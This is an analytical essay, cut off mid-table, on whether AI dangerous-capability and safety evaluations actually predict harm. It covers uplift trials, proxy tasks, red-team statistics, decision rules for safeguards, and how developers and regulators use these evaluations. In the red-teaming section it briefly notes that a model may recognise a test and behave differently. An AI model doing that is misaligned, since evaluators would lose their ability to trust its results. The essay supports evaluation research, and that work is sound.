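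Evidence of incremental validity can depend on the statistical method. In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) found that the economic benchmarks in one collection didn't form a distinct group. Several underlying factors together still predicted scores on those benchmarks better than a single general index did with the linear methods that fitted best, but the single index did better with tree-based methods, which divide the AI models into groups by their scores. Zhu recommends predictive tests alongside the usual analysis of which scores rise and fall together.

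### Experts against novices

The easiest check is to give the test to people whose ability is already known. If working virologists don't score higher than people who have never entered a laboratory, the test has failed. If they do, the scores reflect some difference between experts and novices, though that difference may only be familiarity with the vocabulary.

The comparison with experts is weaker evidence about a model's abilities than about a person's. A virologist who answers troubleshooting questions well has usually also spent years working in a lab, so a high score tends to go with practical skill. A model can learn the answers from text, so its expert-level score doesn't imply that it has a human expert's other abilities, let alone that it can pass them on to a beginner.

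Expert scores have also become less useful as a reference point. When models scored below experts on biology benchmarks, a developer could use that result to help rule out serious risk. That argument no longer works because, according to METR, models now beat experts on most of these benchmarks. The expert comparison also can't show how much more dangerous one model is than another when both score above the expert range.

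### Uplift trials on safe tasks

Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) say in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* that an uplift trial needs at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as web search, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Testing the model alone helps researchers tell whether the volunteers contributed anything or just handed in the model's answer. When volunteers are assigned at random, a difference between the groups of people beyond what chance would produce comes from access to the model.

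Even so, one trial of one model gives only one data point relating scores to outcomes. To show that a test predicts uplift, researchers need comparable trials of many models. METR's post suggests running trials about every six months and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on each model in between. At one model per trial, that would produce ten data points in five years. The post notes that most of the cost is fixed, so researchers could include several models in each trial, but they would need enough volunteers per model to make the comparison reliable.

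Suppose 5% of volunteers succeed without a model. Researchers then need about 80 people in each group for a 95% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 0.05 significance level, and about 720 to detect a rise to 10%. Finer measures of progress can reduce these numbers, but many studies are far too small to detect such increases. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 uplift studies with the people who ran them and found a median of 110 participants, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists biology studies with as few as eight. A small trial that finds no significant uplift therefore doesn't show that uplift is absent. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to use an equivalence test instead, to check whether the data rule out an uplift large enough to matter.

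Control groups are becoming harder to keep free of AI. *STREAM (ChemBio)* warns that search engines now include AI answers, and that volunteers may use commercial models after hours. If a model raises success from 10% to 30%, and a quarter of the control group secretly uses it and benefits equally, the control group's rate will be 15% and the measured uplift will fall from threefold to twofold. Paskov and colleagues add that the model itself may change during the study, or its developer may alter the safety filters, so that early and late volunteers effectively receive different treatments.

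*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study, rejects the search for statistical power. It recommends that researchers describe in detail how a model changes what people do, because regulators and designers don't currently need one yes-or-no answer. Such descriptions can explain why a model helped or failed to, and may reveal an outcome nobody thought to measure. But they can't show how closely uplift follows test scores, and some developers do face a yes-or-no decision about whether to release a model.

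### Forecasts made before the result

Researchers can record predictions before a trial so that no one reinterprets the test scores afterwards to fit the result. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate forecasts), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results of a trial in which novices attempted three laboratory tasks. The median forecast was that 12% would complete all three with the internet alone and 27% with AI models as well. In the trial, 6.6% of novices with the internet alone and 5.2% of those who also had AI models completed all three, and the difference wasn't statistically significant.

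Specialist knowledge didn't prevent forecasting errors. The median virologist expected success rates of 30% and 40%, while the median superforecaster expected 8% and 16%. The groups were too small to rank with confidence, but the result gives reason to doubt expert judgment as a way to convert test scores into estimates of uplift.

It isn't direct evidence against the tests, because the forecasters combined benchmark results with their own beliefs about novices, laboratories and motivation, and any of these could have misled them. To test the scores themselves, researchers would have to publish, before the trial begins, a formula that predicts uplift from scores, and then compare its errors with those of a simpler rule, such as predicting no uplift. They would have to do this repeatedly, because a single result can expose a large error but can't show whether the forecasts are well calibrated.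 Parry and colleagues have collected some forecasts for future trials. After seeing the results, their forecasters expected 7% of novices with AI to succeed in a repeat in 2026 and 11% in 2030.

### From one task to a less similar one

Researchers who can't observe the dangerous task can still test how well scores on one safe task predict performance on others. They might use scores on a set of biology questions to predict performance on an unfamiliar planning exercise, then on a laboratory task, and measure how much less accurate the predictions become as the tasks become less alike. If accuracy falls quickly, they have little reason to extend the prediction to a real attack.

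Gevers and Daelemans used this design with harmless material. The commonsense tests were most consistently useful for predicting scores on two of the eight other tasks, the one about mistaken beliefs and one about whether a sequence of physical events makes sense. To test whether the predictions worked for unfamiliar kinds of models, they built a formula from five families of models and applied it to the sixth, repeating this for each family. For the mistaken-beliefs task, a formula that used only model size and three tests outside commonsense had an R² of about −0.28, which is worse than guessing the average. Adding the commonsense scores raised it to 0.48. For the physical task, adding them raised R² from 0.04 to 0.45.

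Those are real gains, but the team used the same multiple-choice scoring for every task, and they suspect that the two predictable tasks are the ones that work most like the original tests. Going from a test to a volunteer in a laboratory is a much bigger change. When the team adjusted the correlations for model size, family and general ability, none remained statistically significant, though 23 models give little statistical power for that many adjustments. On average, a model's rank shifted by six places between a commonsense test and one of the other tasks, so a person choosing a model by its commonsense score would often have chosen badly.

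### Later incidents

The most direct design is to record every model's score at release and then count the harm people do with that model. This design observes real attackers, with their own motives and resources, and doesn't depend on a proxy task. It is most likely to work in cybersecurity, where many attacks are recorded.

Raw incident counts would mislead because they depend partly on how many people use each model. A model with 5 known incidents and 5 million users has ten times the incident rate of a model with 10 known incidents and 100 million users. Price and ease of access also affect the count, as do the chances of detecting an incident and identifying the model involved. Those chances may be lower for a model that attackers run on their own computers. Researchers can adjust for some of this if developers disclose usage figures, but they can't tell how many incidents a model would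 have caused with a different set of users. They also have to wait for harm to occur before they have enough cases to analyze.

### The harmful-uplift framework

Vaccaro and colleagues offer the most detailed plan for connecting these kinds of evidence. Their basic measure is the harmful capability uplift ratio,

U = (performance of people with the model) / (performance of people without it)

A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means that people succeed five times as often with the model. The ratio is easy to understand, but it doesn't show the starting success rate. A rise from 1% to 5% gives a ratio of 5, while a rise from 40% to 80% gives only 2. If nobody succeeds without the model but someone does with it, the ratio is infinite. The team treats an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny, but in a small trial that flag could easily be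 a false alarm. If none of 30 volunteers succeeds without the model and one of 30 succeeds with it, the data are still consistent with no uplift, and the true success rate without the model could be almost 10%.

Because trials are slow, the team proposes a regression that predicts U for a new model from its benchmark scores, with weights fitted to past trials. Developers would then run new human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a set limit. This would reward designers for producing benchmarks that predict uplift. Little data is currently available to fit the regression. The team's table of public evaluations has nine entries, of which four give no sample size and only one has published data.

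For proxy tasks, they propose a similarity index. Eighteen numbers describe each task's mental demands, fields of knowledge, required resources and kind of risk. A formula compares two tasks' numbers to produce a similarity score, giving more weight to the dimensions that matter most in a given field. Researchers would first choose a range of similarity and show that a proxy predicts performance on other tasks within it ("e.g., an out-of-sample R² > 0.25"). Only then would they extend the prediction to less similar tasks, including the dangerous one.

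In the worked example, the proxy is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire materials that could be misused. The team gives them a similarity of 0.78 and an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. These figures are illustrations with assumed values, and the team says so, but they reveal some faults that anyone adopting the method would have to fix:

- The printed formula gives different answers for the same two tasks depending on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight halves the similarity. With equal weights that add up to 1, the example's similarity is 1.08, and if each weight is 1, it is 0.06.
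- The curve that converts similarity into a chance of validity is nearly flat. With the assumed values, two tasks with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance of passing.
- The two tasks are close on all 14 dimensions that describe thinking, knowledge and resources, and far apart on all four that describe risk. That will often happen, because researchers choose a proxy for being safe, so a good overall score can conceal the differences that matter.

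A more basic difficulty is that the validation procedure requires measuring uplift on the target task. Researchers can do that for safe tasks, but not for the dangerous ones that are the reason for using a proxy. The team's answer is to build up evidence from similar tasks, which is sensible, but the last step to the dangerous task is still an extrapolation.

### Is an R² of 0.25 enough?

Vaccaro and colleagues give no argument for the figure in their main text, and in their appendix they recommend a different one, a minimum correlation of 0.25. That corresponds to an R² of about 0.06, a quarter of the main-text requirement. They attribute the appendix figure to behavioural-science standards for predictive validity and cite Jacob Cohen's *Statistical Power Analysis for the Behavioral Sciences*, which Cohen wrote to help researchers choose sample sizes. The book's well-known rules of thumb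 label correlations of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 small, medium and large, but they aren't standards for deciding whether a safety test is good enough.

An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5 when predictions are calibrated. Suppose that scores and uplift both follow a bell curve, and a developer wants to find the 10% of models with the highest uplift. Flagging the 10% with the highest scores would catch about 32% of those models at a correlation of 0.5, 19% at a correlation of 0.25, and 10% by chance. To catch 90% of them at a correlation of 0.5, the developer would have to flag about 60% of all models. Flagging that many might be acceptable if a flag only leads to a further trial, but the scores would be a poor basis for clearing the rest.

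An R² threshold of 0.25 can also be too strict. In the earlier example, noise reduced a true correlation of 0.7 to an observed 0.47, which gives an R² of 0.22. The test would fail, mostly because the trial was small. But with 12 models, an observed correlation of 0.6 would pass easily even though the true value could be near zero. A more defensible rule would set a minimum for the lower end of the interval as well as for the best estimate, require the trial's reliability to be reported, and base the requirement on how many dangerous models the developer is willing to miss. As it stands, 0.25 is a reasonable threshold for deciding that a proxy deserves more study.

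### Obstacles, and what researchers can do about them

Mass-casualty attacks are so rare that researchers can't wait for enough of them to test whether scores predict them. In *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic with 100,000 deaths at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if models gained certain abilities. The chance of seeing no such epidemic in ten years would be 97% at the lower figure and 86% at the higher one, so a decade without one would barely help researchers choose between the two figures.

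Supporters of the second view reply that researchers can study earlier outcomes, such as whether a novice completes a laboratory task, and estimate the later ones. GovAI's *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* bases its estimates on past cases, comparable events in other fields, forecasts and interviews. Parry and colleagues also asked forecasters how their estimates would change if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, and the median estimate of the risk of a large outbreak rose from 0.3% to 0.7%. This approach makes the assumptions explicit and easier to dispute, but the link between a laboratory task and an epidemic is still a judgment, so only part of the path from test score to epidemic has been tested against outcomes.

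Secrecy makes even the earlier outcomes hard to study. Attackers hide what they do, and companies and governments often keep trial results private. Paskov and colleagues discussed 16 studies, three of which the researchers didn't expect to publish, for commercial or security reasons. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that realistic tests can create security risks. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI institutes to keep secure registers where researchers can file their plans and results and independent reviewers can check them. A few people could then pool the data, but outsiders would have to trust them.

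Safeguards can hide a test's ability to predict harm, because developers who see a high score may prevent the incidents it predicted. Suppose four models score 20, 40, 60 and 80 and would lead to 10, 20, 30 and 40 incidents without safeguards, a perfect correlation. If their developers respond to the scores by adding safeguards to the top two that stop 90% of misuse, the counts become 10, 20, 3 and 4, and the correlation falls to −0.58. Someone who didn't know about the safeguards would conclude that models with higher scores are safer.

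Researchers can avoid this in a trial by giving volunteers a version without safeguards, as the trial in Parry and colleagues' study did for some models. With incident records, they can compare models that have similar safeguards, or treat the safeguards as part of what they are predicting. But developers tend to put the strongest safeguards on their most capable models, so few of those models may be unprotected.

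Models from the same family tend to resemble each other, so they can provide less information than the same number of unrelated models. If the 12 models in the first example provided only as much information as six unrelated ones, the interval around the correlation of 0.6 would widen to about −0.41 to 0.95. Leaving out one family at a time, as Gevers and Daelemans did, shows whether a formula works beyond the families used to build it. This doesn't make up for having few families, and with only six, Gevers and Daelemans treat their results as descriptive.

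The models that developers most need to assess are usually more capable than any in the earlier data. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) shows how a relationship can shift when the sample changes. The correlation between general capability and a measure of misalignment was −0.45 among its first 21 models, 0.07 among 19 models added later, and −0.16 among all 40. The interval for the change includes zero, so chance could explain the change, but a developer who had relied on the original figure would have been too confident in it. Uplift may also rise suddenly. If a model helps with four of five necessary steps, volunteers may keep failing until a new version helps with the fifth.

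Researchers can rehearse for this by fitting a formula to older models and testing it on newer ones, which is a harder test than using a random selection of models. They can also rerun the human trial when a model's scores go beyond the earlier range. They shouldn't rely on the regression alone to decide when to rerun it, because a formula fitted to models that gave little help may miss the jump that should trigger a trial. METR's fixed schedule avoids that dependence but leaves a gap of several months in which people are already using the new model. According to the post, the gap is acceptable only where the developer can tighten safeguards afterwards and misuse in the meantime is unlikely. A developer that has released a model's weights for download can't take them back when the trial results arrive.

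## The third view: fit the evidence to the claim and the decision

A developer that has to decide next month whether to release a model can't wait for years of uplift trials, so it has to act on tests whose predictive power nobody has measured. On the third view, whether it is right to do so depends on what it infers from the scores and what it then does. The same score can be ample evidence for one claim and far too weak for another, so people who hold this view judge a test's validity separately for each claim and decision it is used to support.

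### From valid tests to valid claims

The idea comes from psychology. In 1955 Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued that researchers validate the inferences they draw from a test rather than the test itself. For traits such as anxiety, where no single outcome can serve as the criterion, they proposed checking whether scores relate to other measurements as a theory of the trait predicts. Samuel Messick later treated every kind of validity evidence as part of one judgment about how people interpret and use scores, including the consequences of using them. Michael Kane turned this into a procedure called argument-based validation, in which the tester writes down each step from the score to the decision, states what each step assumes, and checks the weakest assumptions most thoroughly.

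In the typing example, the manager needs only an accurate count and a working clock to claim that an applicant copied 60 words a minute. He needs criterion-related evidence to claim that she will be productive. If he wants to reject everyone who types fewer than 40 words a minute, he also has to consider how many good typists he would turn away and how much a bad hire would cost him.

Some psychologists reject this usage. In 2004, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that validity belongs to the test, which is valid if the attribute it is meant to measure exists and differences in that attribute cause differences in scores. The disagreement is partly about the word "valid", since someone who uses it in Borsboom's sense still needs reasons for acting on a score.

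### Three claims from one set of scores

Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement to Meaning*, apply the claim-based view to AI. They first ask whether a claim is about something testers can measure directly, such as accuracy on the algebra questions in a particular textbook, or about a construct, an abstract quality such as mathematical reasoning that testers can only infer. They then ask whether the claim concerns the property that was measured or a different one, and whether the argument depends on a construct in between. A claim needs more evidence the further it goes beyond what was measured. For example, a model that solves olympiad problems can probably answer textbook algebra questions too, because the two overlap. But solving olympiad problems is weak evidence of human-level mathematical reasoning, which involves much more than solving set problems.

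"The model answers these items" is a claim about what the testers measured. Supporting it requires a correct answer key, a reliable grader and enough repetitions, and it stays true even if the model memorised the answers. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. Many readers would take the phrase to mean more than that.

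Even a claim this modest can be ambiguous. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's report on Claude 2, an early model. Four of the 328 prompts led to a response that graders judged more harmful than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all. The published figures give the share of prompts that led to such a response, about 1.2%, but not the share of responses judged more harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

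Question sets are given to the model and not to novices, so using the scores to support the claim "the model could help a novice" usually depends on a construct, such as the ability to troubleshoot laboratory work. Testers need content evidence that the items cover the problems novices run into, construct evidence that the scores reflect troubleshooting and not recall, and criterion-related evidence that novices can use the advice. An uplift trial can check, without relying on test scores, the narrower claim that novices complete a particular laboratory task more often with the model.

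The claim "releasing the model raises risk" compares what would happen with the release to what would happen without it. Whether it is true depends on the safeguards, who gets access, and what attackers can already obtain elsewhere. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations have to apply for access to Mythos in those fields. The same evidence of capability has to support both release decisions, and it could be strong enough for one but too weak for the other.

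Some developers compare their model with models that are already public. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) concludes that a fairly small coding model adds no serious risk because it generally performs at or below the level of three open models. Tests used for this comparison only need to rank the models correctly, whereas a claim about absolute danger would need tests that show how dangerous a model is.

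However, a test can't rank models if it is too hard for all of them. None of the four models fully broke into any of ten practice machines, and each solved only one or two of twelve exploitation challenges. On a set of 40 security challenges, Meta's model solved 10 and the others solved 7, 10 and 11. If those 40 are a random sample of similar challenges, 10 successes are consistent with a true rate from about 13% to 41%, so the test could easily miss a sizeable difference.

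The baseline for comparison can also rise over time. If each new open model is slightly more dangerous than the last and then becomes part of the baseline, the risk can grow substantially without any developer reporting an increase. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* warns that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards.

Tests may rank models usefully even when the scores are inaccurate. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes a study of models' behavior rather than their capabilities. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in ordinary use. But some models respected warnings more often in ordinary use than in comparable tests, so their test scores made them look worse than they were. These results support a claim that one model behaves better than another, but not an estimate of how often either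 will misbehave.

### Why it is harder to rule a capability out

When a model completes a task, testers know it can do at least that much. A failure is harder to interpret, because the cause may be poor elicitation. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests can set a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper one.

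Their main example comes from cybersecurity. In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a common type of software flaw. Other researchers gave the same model better tools and a better way of working, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and 100% with repeated attempts. The 5% was a lower bound on the model's ability, and anyone who treated it as a ceiling would have been badly wrong. A lower bound also covers only the task the model completed, so testers still have to argue that success would carry over to a real target.

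*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) examines what a developer assumes when it treats a model's failure on a proxy task as reassurance. The developer assumes that success at the proxy is necessary for success at the dangerous task. To show that a model has a dangerous capability, the developer instead needs success at the proxy to be sufficient for success at the dangerous task.

These requirements favour different tests. A realistic exercise that covers the whole activity is good for showing a capability, since a model that passes it can probably carry out the activity in practice. But a model may fail because of an obstacle that a human attacker would get around, so failure is weak evidence of safety. An easy test of one indispensable skill is more useful for showing that a model lacks the capability, since failing it may be strong evidence of that, even though passing it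 is little evidence that the model can do the rest.

It can be hard to tell whether a skill is indispensable. The typing manager might assume that nobody who types fewer than 40 words a minute can do the job, and then meet an applicant who uses dictation software. An attacker may likewise have a route that the testers didn't think of.

Barnett and Thiergart list two further assumptions behind a claim that an existing model is safe. The threat model must include every route an attacker could exploit, and the testers must draw out the model's abilities at least as well as an attacker would. They think a developer might be able to justify both for deliberate misuse, because it can give its testers advantages over the public. For example, testers can use a version without safety training and train it further, while the public gets only a monitored service. Those advantages largely disappear if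 the developer publishes the model's weights or someone steals them. They are also more likely to be enough against amateurs than against a government. It is therefore easier to defend the claim that an amateur can't get dangerous help from the public service than the claim that nobody can get it from the model.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and to halt development if the experts find the justifications inadequate. The disclosure rule seems hard to object to, except where details could help attackers. The halt is more contentious because they also say that developers can't currently justify many of the assumptions, so applying it strictly could stop work on models that pose little danger. A regulator could accept their analysis and still let the amount of evidence required depend on how serious a mistake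 would be.

### What a clean result is worth

A negative result is useful if it is much more likely to come from a safe model than from a dangerous one, so testers don't need strict necessity in practice. Kaur works out how useful such a result is in red teaming, where testers send a model prompts designed to produce harmful answers and count how many succeed.

If a model would answer 1% of such prompts harmfully, the chance that it gives no harmful answer to 520 independent prompts is 0.5%, so a clean result is good evidence against a rate that high. If it would answer 0.01% harmfully, the chance of a clean result is 95%, so a clean result is almost no evidence against a rate that low. To bring the chance of wrongly clearing a model below 5%, testers need 299 independent prompts if the rate is 1%, but 29,956 if it is 0.01%. They need more if many of the prompts are variations on each other.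 In one of Kaur's illustrations, the prompts come in groups of 25 with a modest correlation within each group, and 520 of them provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

This partly answers Barnett and Thiergart. If 520 independent trials produce no harmful answers, testers can be 95% confident that the rate of harmful answers is below 0.57%. But this upper bound applies only to prompts like those in the test, used in the same way. Kaur agrees that a clean result is practically no evidence about whether some other procedure could elicit the harmful answer.

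Even the narrower bound may not apply to real use. Kaur compared two well-known sets of attack prompts with 9,089 real user queries. On a scale where 1 means practically identical wording, average similarity was 0.18 among the attack prompts and 0.057 between the attack prompts and the real queries. But most of the real queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how closely the attack prompts resemble what attackers ask.

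Testers can learn more from each attempt by using better methods. If a red team gets a harmful answer from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure against a new model reduces the odds that the model is dangerous to a ninth of what they were. With a fixed list of prompts, the same reduction would take about 4,400 clean answers if the test had to distinguish a harm rate of one in a thousand from half that rate. But if the red team succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, its failure would reduce the odds by only a third. A high success rate against dangerous models therefore isn't enough to make a red team's failures informative. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) discusses more generally when attack success rates count as measurements of a system's safety at all.

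To find out how often a procedure detects a dangerous model, testers need a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their procedures detect them. A detection rate measured on a positive control may be too high for a new model that recognises the test and behaves differently.

### When a test should change the decision

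The probability that a model is dangerous, given its test result, depends on the probability before the test. Suppose 10% of new models have some dangerous capability, and a test flags 90% of the models that have it (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of those that don't (its specificity).

Out of 1,000 models, 100 have the capability, and the test flags 90 of them and misses 10. Of the 900 without it, the test wrongly flags 180 and clears 720. So 270 models test positive, and 90 of them, or 33%, have the capability. Of the 730 that test negative, 10, or 1.4%, have it. A model that tests positive is therefore still more likely than not to lack the capability, while a negative result sounds very reassuring.

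Whether to act depends on the cost of each kind of error. Let L be the cost of leaving a dangerous model without safeguards divided by the cost of putting unnecessary safeguards on a harmless one. Unnecessary safeguards cost something, since they block legitimate research and annoy paying customers. If safeguards prevent the harm, they are worth having when

(probability of the capability) / (probability of no capability) > 1/L

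These odds are 1 to 9 before the test, 1 to 2 after a positive result and 1 to 72 after a negative one. Kaur uses the same rule to work out how much evidence a release requires. The rule leads to the following decisions.

| Missing a dangerous model costs | With no test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| the same as unnecessary safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards | No safeguards |
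| 5 times as much | No safeguards | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 20 times as much | Safeguards | Safeguards | No safeguards |
| 100 times as much | Safeguards | Safeguards | Safeguards |

At a ratio of 5, a positive result justifies safeguards even though the model is probably harmless. At a ratio of 100, safeguards are justified even after a negative result, when the model is almost certainly harmless. The test can't change the decision in that case, and the developer would need a better test to justify removing the safeguards.

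The calculations so far assume that the sensitivity and specificity are known. For an unvalidated test they are guesses, and a wrong guess affects the negative result more. Suppose the testers elicited the model's abilities poorly, and the true sensitivity is 0.5. The chance that the model has the capability after a positive result falls from 33% to 22%, so safeguards are worthwhile at ratios above 3.6 instead of above 2. The chance after a negative result rises from 1.4% to 6.5%, and the highest ratio at which the developer can do without safeguards falls from 72 to about 14.

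A developer whose ratio is 20 should use safeguards after a positive result, whether the test's sensitivity is 0.9 or 0.5. Even if the test were worthless, the chance of danger would still be 10%, which is enough to justify them. After a negative result, the developer should remove the safeguards if the sensitivity is 0.9 but keep them if it is 0.5. It can therefore act on a positive result from an unvalidated test without knowing how good the test is, but it needs to know this before removing safeguards after a negative result.

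At a ratio of 100, a test with this specificity would need a sensitivity of about 93% for a negative result to justify removal. That would be difficult to demonstrate, because even if the test caught every positive control, testers would need about 40 independent controls to be 95% confident that its sensitivity was that high.

The right ratio also depends on who is choosing it. A developer loses sales from unnecessary safeguards, but other people bear most of the harm from a catastrophe. If the public's loss from a missed dangerous model is 100 times the developer's loss from unnecessary safeguards, and the developer bears a twentieth of the public's loss, the developer's own ratio is 5. It would then remove safeguards after a negative result that should not satisfy anyone else.

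### Precaution in practice

Developers already act on results they regard as inconclusive. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having "High" biological capability, which triggered stronger safeguards. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and described the decision as precautionary. A few weeks earlier, Anthropic had activated stricter protections for one of its models. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that the existing tests weren't strong evidence that models could enable amateurs to make biological weapons. It still considered Anthropic's decision largely justified because the tests showed that such risks were plausible.

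A developer that adopts safeguards for one capability level as a precaution still has to rule out the next level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 if it could in effect replace the rare experts whose scarcity limits the development of new ones. Anthropic judged that its model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and kept the biological safeguards it had used for the previous version. An error in the CB-1 judgment would mostly inconvenience users, since that judgment leads to safeguards. The CB-2 judgment needs the stronger kind of evidence because it claims that a capability is absent.

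Anthropic reached the same conclusion about CB-2 for Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes some of the evidence from the model's system card. Expert participants used the model on two research scenarios, and 13 of 16 in one and 14 of 16 in the other said they couldn't have completed the task within 16 hours without it. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. But no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel its ideas were.

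The participants weren't compared with a group working without the model, so their answers are guesses about what they would have done without it. The feasibility scores are more relevant to a claim that the model can't replace experts. But they also depend on how well the teams used the model, and the teams reported problems with the software around it. Thezvi agrees with the decision but wants to know what higher number would have changed it. Without a number set in advance, an outsider can't tell whether any test result would have changed the decision.

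Meta's report openly discusses the limits of its evidence under a "benchmark coverage and construct validity" heading in both the cybersecurity section and the chemical and biological one. It says that the cybersecurity tests underrepresent long attacks, cloud systems and deception, and that the biology tests don't cover every capability that could help in practice. Meta also assumes that a malicious user isn't an expert in developing language models, so it didn't test what happens when someone retrains the model for harmful purposes. That assumption matters a lot because anyone can download the model's weights, so one expert could retrain the model and share the result with people who lack that skill. Meta states the assumption, as Barnett and Thiergart recommend, but doesn't justify it.

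*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains more broadly that companies publish results that often look strong, then say the model is safe without explaining how the results support that conclusion. Kane's procedure is designed to expose that kind of gap, and some reports now resemble it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, breaks its argument about misaligned models into eight numbered claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that the threat modelling is sufficient. A critic can attack a particular claim without first reconstructing the whole argument.

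Anthropic's November recommendations mostly concern safety evaluations, which the company defines as measures of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, as distinct from its capabilities. Anthropic discusses construct validity because a model that refuses every question about suicide would do well on a refusal test but fail people in a crisis. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, the company gives priority to defining the target before testing, checking AI graders against human judgment, and reporting uncertainty. Graders need checking because they may pass a response that contains harmful information on the grounds that it also contains a warning, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. These steps would improve the evidence for claims about what a model did in a test,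 but a developer could follow all of them and still have no evidence on how well its scores predict harm.

### What regulators ask for

Salaudeen and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, a status that brings heavier obligations. A developer can demonstrate compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice. Under the Code, evaluations should have high internal validity (a result reflects what the testers say it reflects), external validity (the result holds outside the test) and reproducibility. Testers should also draw out a model's abilities as well as realistic misusers could. These requirements address two of Barnett and Thiergart's assumptions, proxy validity and elicitation, but don't specify how much evidence is enough.

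California's SB-53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, and they can be fined up to $1 million for violating it. The force of the law therefore depends on how precisely each company wrote its framework. When the safety organisation SaferAI assessed twelve frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that hasn't stated its risk tolerance also hasn't fixed the cost ratio in the decision rule, so it can look at the results first and then decide that the evidence was sufficient.

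Outside evaluators can check some of this if they see more than the public does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators. Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, which reduces the influence of the private cost ratio. Evaluators can examine the elicitation, the positive controls and the unstated assumptions behind a negative result, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

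## Does matching a test to the task make it predict better?

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help with a biological attack can write questions based on the steps of an attack or use an ordinary biology exam. People who favor the attack-based questions expect them to predict danger better. Employers make a similar assumption when they build a hiring test from the job's own tasks, and personnel psychologists have looked for evidence that these tests predict job performance better.

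Kevin Murphy, a psychologist at Pennsylvania State University, argued in *Content Validation Is Useful for Many Things* (2009) that an employer can learn little or nothing about how well a test predicts performance by comparing its content with the job's. He found little empirical support for the idea that a closer match raises validity. The studies he cites include Jones and Ree (1998), who found that differences in the abilities jobs require did not change how well aptitude scores predicted performance, and Ree, Earles and Teachout (1994), who concluded that what predicts job performance is "not much more than *g*", the general ability that most mental tests share.

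Murphy still thought the comparison was useful. A test that resembles the job is easier to defend in court, applicants accept it more readily, and outsiders can see how its designers built it. But if he is right, an employer could satisfy the 1978 federal rules with a content study that provides little evidence of who will do the job well.

### Why different batteries rank people alike

Murphy also had a statistical reason to doubt that content could matter much. A group of tests shows positive manifold when every test correlates positively with every other, so that people who do well on one tend to do well on the rest. But *g versus c*, a comparison of individual and collective intelligence, notes that tables of correlations from intelligence tests often contain low, zero or negative values. Murphy's argument depends only on a general tendency toward positive correlations, but that tendency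 must extend to job performance as well as to the tests.

Suppose an employer has two separate batteries of four tests. One battery resembles the job and the other doesn't, and every pair among the eight tests correlates at 0.5. If each test has a variance of 1, the variance of a battery's total is the sum of four variances and twelve covariances:

4 × 1 + 12 × 0.5 = 10

Each of the four tests in one battery has a covariance of 0.5 with each of the four in the other, so the covariance between the totals is 16 × 0.5 = 8. The correlation between the totals is therefore

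8 / √(10 × 10) = 0.8

If the totals follow bell curves, the two batteries will rank two randomly chosen applicants in the same order about 80% of the time. But only about 56% of the applicants in the top 10% on one battery would also be in the top 10% on the other.

With k tests in each battery and a correlation of r between every pair, the totals correlate at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). This rises quickly as the batteries get longer:

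| Correlation between tests | One test in each battery | Four tests in each | Ten tests in each |
|---|---|---|---|
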